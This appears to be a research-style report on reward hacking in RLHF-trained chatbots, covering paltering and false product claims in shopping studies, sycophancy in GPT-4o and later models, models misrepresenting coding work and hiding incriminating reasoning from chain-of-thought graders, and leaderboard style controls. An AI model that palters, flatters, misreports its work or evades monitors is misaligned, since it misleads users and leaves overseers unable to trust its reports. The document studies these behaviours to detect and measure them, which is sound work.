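Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, but used a newer Llama model, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

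They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their control run doesn't fit that explanation. It kept the newer model and the reasoning step but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward hacking was gone, so the change of model or the reasoning step must account for part of the difference.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces persuasive wrong answers, but not the finding that people accepted most of these particular wrong answers in the reading task. About 28% of the repaired policy's answers were still wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those are because Chandna's group didn't repeat the human study. The group also didn't retrain on the programming task, but it found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged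 dense, unreadable code.

### Paltering

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements that leave out the important facts. Someone might answer the leftover-rice question by saying that heating rice until it steams kills most live bacteria, and that people eat reheated rice every day. Both statements are true, so a rater who looked up each one would find nothing wrong, but the answer leaves out the toxin.

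*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared each of two Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. In 1,200 shopping scenarios, the model acts as a shop assistant that sees a table of product features, while the shopper sees only prices. Another language model, o3-mini, labeled the answers for paltering, unverified claims (assertions without evidence), weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases") and empty rhetoric (attractive language with no content).

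The next table shows how much more often each fault appeared after RLHF, apparently in percentage points. The remaining columns give regression estimates of how much each fault changed the value of the shopper's purchase when the other three stayed the same.

| Fault | Change in frequency | Effect on purchase before RLHF | Effect on purchase after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | +57.8 | −0.49 | −0.89 |
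| Unverified claims | +55.6 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | −0.15 | +0.04 |

Paltering became more common and more strongly associated with worse purchases, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a shift toward subtler, more selective truths. But all four faults increased, including empty rhetoric, which any reader can see. The models seem to have done more of whatever pleased the evaluators, rather than replaced an obvious fault with a hidden one. The regression can't show that paltering caused the worse purchases, because paltering may be most common when no cheap product meets the shopper's needs, and those shoppers have more to lose anyway.

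Outright false claims also became more common. When the table listed the cheapest product as lacking the feature the shopper wanted, the 8-billion-parameter model claimed it had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Anyone with the table would catch these claims at once, but the shopper doesn't have it, so the claims can go unnoticed without being subtle.

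One of the paper's examples of paltering combines several faults. A shopper insists on a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Before RLHF, the model names the two products that have one and recommends the cheaper. After RLHF, it recommends a still cheaper product that "may meet your requirement", although the product table doesn't specify its filter. The model praises the product's bagless design but doesn't mention that it is heavy and noisy. It also calls the product popular with customers, which the table doesn't support.

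The researchers also tested whether the models had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked each model separately whether a product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between that probability and the model's claim to the shopper|

An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with what the model internally represents as true. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The models still represented the facts reasonably well but reported them less faithfully. A developer can run this check, but shoppers can't because they see only the answer.

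Paltering grew much less in other settings, by 7.9 points in scenarios with 100 assistant roles and by 4.1 points on political questions. Many prompts in the role scenarios tell the assistant to promote something, such as a used car with engine trouble, so some of the paltering there may come from following instructions.

### How well people recognize paltering

Liang and colleagues checked the o3-mini labels with 1,200 people. For each of 30 answers, ten people judged whether it contained a given fault. Agreement among the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.11 for paltering, 0.03 for weasel words and 0.18 for each of the other two faults. The majority verdict matched o3-mini's label on 70% of the answers for paltering and 90% for unverified claims.

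These people saw only the user's question and the answer, not the background facts that the assistant had. They could notice that an answer seemed one-sided, but they had to guess what it left out. Ordinary users are in a similar position. The missing facts probably explain some of the disagreement about paltering, but they can't explain why people agreed even less about weasel words, which are visible in the answer. The study therefore shows that people judge all four faults unreliably, but not that paltering is the hardest to recognize.

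In a follow-up, 300 people read o3-mini's explanation before deciding whether they agreed with it. For paltering, they agreed in 92% of individual judgements. People may recognize an omission once it is pointed out, or they may defer to a confident explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation probably influenced these judgements.

### What it takes to catch each exploit

A rater reading one answer and a developer testing thousands can catch different things, so the table treats them separately.

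| Feature | What a rater needs | How a developer can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Attention | Count the words |
| Agreement | Knowledge that the user is wrong | Reverse the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes |
| Overconfidence | The right answer | Compare stated confidence with accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Selective framing | The facts the answer left out | List the relevant facts in advance and count which ones are missing |

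Length is the easiest feature to measure, but raters don't always penalize it. Those in Hosking's study gave longer texts higher scores until repetition became a problem. A developer can count words automatically, but someone still has to decide which ones are unnecessary.

Reversing the user's opinion works only when the user has stated one, so it misses most social sycophancy. It also misses a model that praises everybody.

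Measuring overconfidence requires questions with known answers. Developers have many such questions for trivia and mathematics but few for advice, where confident mistakes may matter more. A policy can also be well calibrated on trivia but overconfident elsewhere.

Selective framing requires the most preparation. Liang's shopping test works because the researchers wrote the product tables, so they know everything the assistant could have mentioned. For a question about a medical treatment or tax policy, someone must first decide which facts a fair answer must include, and experts may disagree about that.

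Raters need more information to catch confident tone and selective framing than to catch length. Whether they also need more than they would to catch flattery depends on whether they share the user's mistake. Hosking's error counts support the claim about confident tone, but the evidence about selective framing is much weaker.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that exploits escalate through levels defined by the part of the training system they act on, not by how easily people notice them. Length, formatting and flattery are all at the lowest level, and an authoritative tone seems to belong there too. A policy that began to sound more confident under a length penalty would therefore stay at that level, even though its new fault would be harder for raters to notice.

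Reading a model's internal activations might reveal what raters miss, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than chance on incorrect programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to deceive.

### A design with a patched and an unpatched arm

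None of these studies compares a patched policy with an unpatched one. Hosking's group varied the instructions given to finished models. Wen's and Liang's groups compared models before and after RLHF, and Wen's group added a policy trained on correctness. Chandna's group changed the model, the information and the prompt, and used no raters. The results suggest that hidden exploits can earn approval, as the worry requires, but they can't show that patching a visible exploit increases hidden ones. The length-penalty experiment on a 3-billion-parameter policy did compare patched and unpatched policies and found higher stated confidence under the penalty, but it had no human raters.

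Researchers could combine the two designs by training four versions of one starting model: one without a patch, one with a length penalty, one with training data against sycophancy, and one with both patches. They would adjust β so that all four ended at the same KL distance from the starting model, and repeat each run with several seeds. Some questions would have known answers, and others would be advice scenarios with a list of relevant facts written in advance.

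Raters would judge the answers under a time limit, without knowing which policy wrote them, and say whether each answer was right and whether it left out anything important. Other raters, with the correct answers, the lists of facts and unlimited time, would determine which answers were actually faulty. The main outcome would be the share of faulty answers that the time-limited raters accepted.

If this share rose by the same amount after training in all four versions, the cause would be the training, not the patches. If it rose more in the patched versions, that would be direct evidence of concealment from humans. The researchers would also have to report how many faulty answers each version produced, because a patch that made the remaining faults harder to catch might still leave users better off if it also halved the number of faults.

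A length penalty will make answers leave out more facts simply because they are shorter, so counting omissions is not enough to measure paltering. Paltering is one-sided, so the researchers should compare how often answers omit facts that count against their advice with how often they omit facts that support it. If both rates rose equally, the penalty would only have made answers less complete, but if the policy mostly dropped unfavourable facts, its answers would have become more misleading.

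The study would have to be larger than Wen's, whose figures for accepted wrong answers come from roughly 100 questions per setting. With 100 faulty answers per version, a study could reliably detect a change of about 20 percentage points, such as from 45% to 65%. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 390 faulty answers per version. If half the answers shown were faulty, raters would need to judge about 780 per version. At three minutes each, that comes to 39 hours per version and 156 hours for all four versions, about the same as the 150 hours of human evaluation in Wen's study.

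## What happened when released chatbots and leaderboards were patched

Chatbot developers and leaderboard operators have patched several visible exploits and documented some of what followed. These documents can show that another exploit appeared after a patch, but they are weaker evidence that the patch caused it, because a new release usually includes other changes too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

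On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was much more flattering and agreeable. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

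An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point below a candid one on the primary signal and one point above it on user ratings. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the primary signal's weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

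OpenAI's update wasn't meant to stop an exploit, so the episode is not a case of displacement. It is relevant to concealment, though, because the tests missed an exploit that became obvious once many people used the model. Results on the fixed tests were generally good, and the few users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch checks tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive user signals. The problem was clear within two days of the full release.

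The rollback reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show which changes caused the problem. OpenAI lists user feedback, memory and fresher data among the changes, and says each had looked beneficial individually. Its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, saying the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Training GPT-5 against sycophancy

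The real patch came with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, reports that the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. It also gives results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access. The last row below is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

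| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed prompts | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| SimpleQA, right | 44% | 46% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 52% | 47% |
| SimpleQA, no answer | 4% | 7% |

In early tests on real traffic, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users. Its rate of false claims was also 26% lower on prompts resembling real conversations.

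These results are evidence against one kind of displacement, in which a model trained to flatter less states more falsehoods with confidence. But OpenAI was also training GPT-5 to make fewer factual errors, which could have masked an increase caused by the sycophancy patch. GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two categories of disallowed content, but OpenAI had also changed its safety training. The published figures are not enough to attribute any of these differences to a single training change.

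The sycophancy score also has a weakness if the evaluation's graders looked for the same things as the training reward. It would then fall even if the model had moved to kinds of flattery they didn't count. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, grants that GPT-4o's flattery was too obnoxious to disguise and that making it subtler was a large short-term improvement. Its longer-term concern is that training against one particular misbehaviour leaves a version that users don't notice.

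### Complaints about tone

Over the next seven months, users complained about ChatGPT's tone in several other ways.

| Date | Complaint | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 felt too formal | A warmer version, with touches such as "Good question" |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar | An investigation of its verbal tics |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant could feel "cringe" and presume to know users' emotions | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |

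The August statement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy but gave no figure. The claim needs a figure because, in the experiment that trained models to be warmer, they also affirmed more false beliefs. The complaint about GPT-5.2 appears in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*. Its replacement, GPT-5.3 Instant, had to become both less hesitant and less declarative, which suggests that earlier tuning had gone too far in both directions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks".

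All of these faults were visible, but that is no evidence that exploits stayed visible, because a record of user complaints can't include exploits that users don't notice.

### Goblins

The best-documented new exploit of this period was an odd habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

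The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it used the words more than its predecessor. OpenAI found many examples of them in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

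The goblins are loosely connected to sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities, and *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) presented Nerdy and three others as a remedy. If that is right, a remedy for one exploit introduced a new reward with its own exploit. This differs from displacement, in which blocking flattery would itself have made goblins more rewarding, and OpenAI doesn't link the goblins to the sycophancy fix. The new exploit was also easier to see than the old one.

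### Sycophancy and honesty in the 2026 models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Its latest figures, summarized in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), come from an automated audit that scored models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Anthropic ran about 4,000 investigations per model, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap, unless many of the investigations were near-copies of one another. But the averages don't distinguish frequent mild sycophancy from rare severe sycophancy. A model would average 1.60 if it scored 2 in 60% of investigations and 1 in the rest, or if it scored 10 in about 7% and 1 in the rest.

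*FIGS* (2026), an independent multi-turn test, gives the full distribution of scores. The table shows results for two OpenAI models on 390 samples each. Any score above 1 is a failure.

| Score | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pass) | 180 | 283 |
| 2 (mild) | 129 | 87 |
| 3 | 31 | 8 |
| 4 (severe) | 50 | 12 |

The failure rate halved, from 54% for Sol to 27% for the newer Astra. Mild failures made up 61% of Sol's failures and 81% of Astra's, so Astra's remaining sycophancy is typically milder and perhaps harder to notice. Mild failures still became a third less common. We would expect this pattern if severe failures were easier to remove, even if no exploit had grown.

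OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol misrepresents its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra and fails to admit that a search tool is broken ten times as often. Astra also makes substantially fewer factual errors on conversations in which users had reported one. However, a model can make fewer mistakes without being better calibrated if it sounds just as sure of those that remain.

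In the simulations of internal coding tasks described in that card, Astra drew about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The graders judged the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop could reflect less legible reasoning. But that can't explain the whole drop, because in a test that measured actions, Sol attacked a planted shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The evidence of hidden reasoning also comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Fewer flags together with less legible reasoning still fits the popular worry, although these results concern cheating on tasks and not the tone of answers.

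Sycophancy also persists on some topics more than the average suggests. In an Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted on Willison's weblog, a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, two topics where few questions have answers that anyone can check.

The published tests also do not always cover the system that people use. OpenAI ran its deception tests without the instructions that its products normally include to discourage deception. A figure measured through a chatbot's programming interface may not hold for its app, or the reverse. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two for four chatbots on matched prompts, using an adapted version of ELEPHANT.

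### Leaderboards that correct for style

Leaderboard patches change how evaluators count wins, and developers can then adapt to the new count. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge a chatbot's answers against a baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then set the length difference to zero to estimate the win rate as if both answers were the same length. A chatbot that wins 60% of comparisons has a lead of 0.41 on the regression's log-odds scale. If length accounts for 0.3 of that lead, the corrected win rate is about 53%.

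They tested the correction by telling the baseline model to write longer or shorter answers and comparing these with its usual ones. The longer answers won 64.3% of comparisons before the correction and 51.6% after it. The shorter answers won 22.9% before and 41.9% after. The correction removed most of the advantage of padding, but shorter answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because they left out useful material.

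Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. Tianle Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the ranking:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + c · (x_A − x_B))

The adjusted ranking estimates each model's strength separately from the weight that voters give to an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, so it compares models as if their answers had the same style. GPT-4o mini fell under this ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

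In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version optimized for conversation, which gave long answers full of emoji. With style control, this version ranked fifth. The publicly released version entered the ranking at about 32nd. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

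The main ranking didn't apply style control at the time, so Meta's variant did well on a leaderboard that still rewarded length. Its result therefore isn't an example of a developer getting around the control. Applying style control moved the variant from second to fifth, which shows that the control removed part of its advantage. The rest may have come from quality, or from features that the control left out. Arena's operators soon introduced a sentiment control, which also adjusts for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds.

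OpenAI patches one of its own evaluations in a similar way. HealthBench grades medical answers against a list of criteria, and longer answers have more chances to meet them. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, scored 50.7 before this adjustment and 53.3 after it, while the older GPT-5.5 Instant scored 50.9 and 51.4. Luna's whole gain on this test therefore came from writing answers 355 characters shorter. That may be a real improvement, since equally good advice is better in fewer words. But the adjustment also lets a developer raise the score by cutting text that the criteria don't cover, which may include hedges.

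| Control | Adjusts for | What developers could still optimize |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Length | Formatting, flattery, confident tone |
| Arena style control | Length, headers, bold text, lists | Emoji, flattery, confident tone |
| Arena sentiment control | Emoji, positive or negative tone | Confident tone, selective framing |
| OpenAI's HealthBench adjustment | Length | Brevity, confident tone |

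The Arena controls moved from counting words and symbols to classifying tone. This may be because developers were chasing subtler exploits, or only because words and symbols were easier to measure first. No control on answers stops developers from testing many variants privately and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was.

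### Figures that would make the record informative

OpenAI says it tests many training adjustments independently before combining them, so some of the runs needed to study displacement may already exist. For the April 2025 update, the most useful addition would be a set of runs that each leave out one change, because the changes had looked harmless separately but failed together. For GPT-5, it would be the same training without the sycophancy reward. OpenAI could score both versions on length, refusals, undeserved praise, and how well stated confidence matches accuracy, which a test of the patched feature alone would miss.

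Measuring trends across releases requires the same test and grader each time. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its newest ones, because the policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns some older models on current tests, but sometimes uses later versions of those models than the ones it first launched. Developers also decide which results to publish, and fixing the list of measures before training would prevent them from dropping one after it got worse. Reporting the share of answers at each level of severity, as *FIGS* does, would show changes that an average hides.

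Arena's operators could check for displacement without training any models. They have the answers that users voted on, so they could plot the average length, formatting, emoji use and tone of new models' answers by release date and mark when each control took effect. If emoji use began to rise only after style control became the main ranking, that would be some evidence of displacement, while an earlier rise would point to some other cause.

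Such a plot can't include a feature that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI first counted uses of "goblin" because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for the word to be added to a check of verbal tics. Once someone suspects a word, it is easy to count in old conversations, but selective framing is much harder to count afterwards. Developers who kept retired models, or a fixed set of those models' answers to questions with known relevant facts, could apply a new measure to every earlier release.
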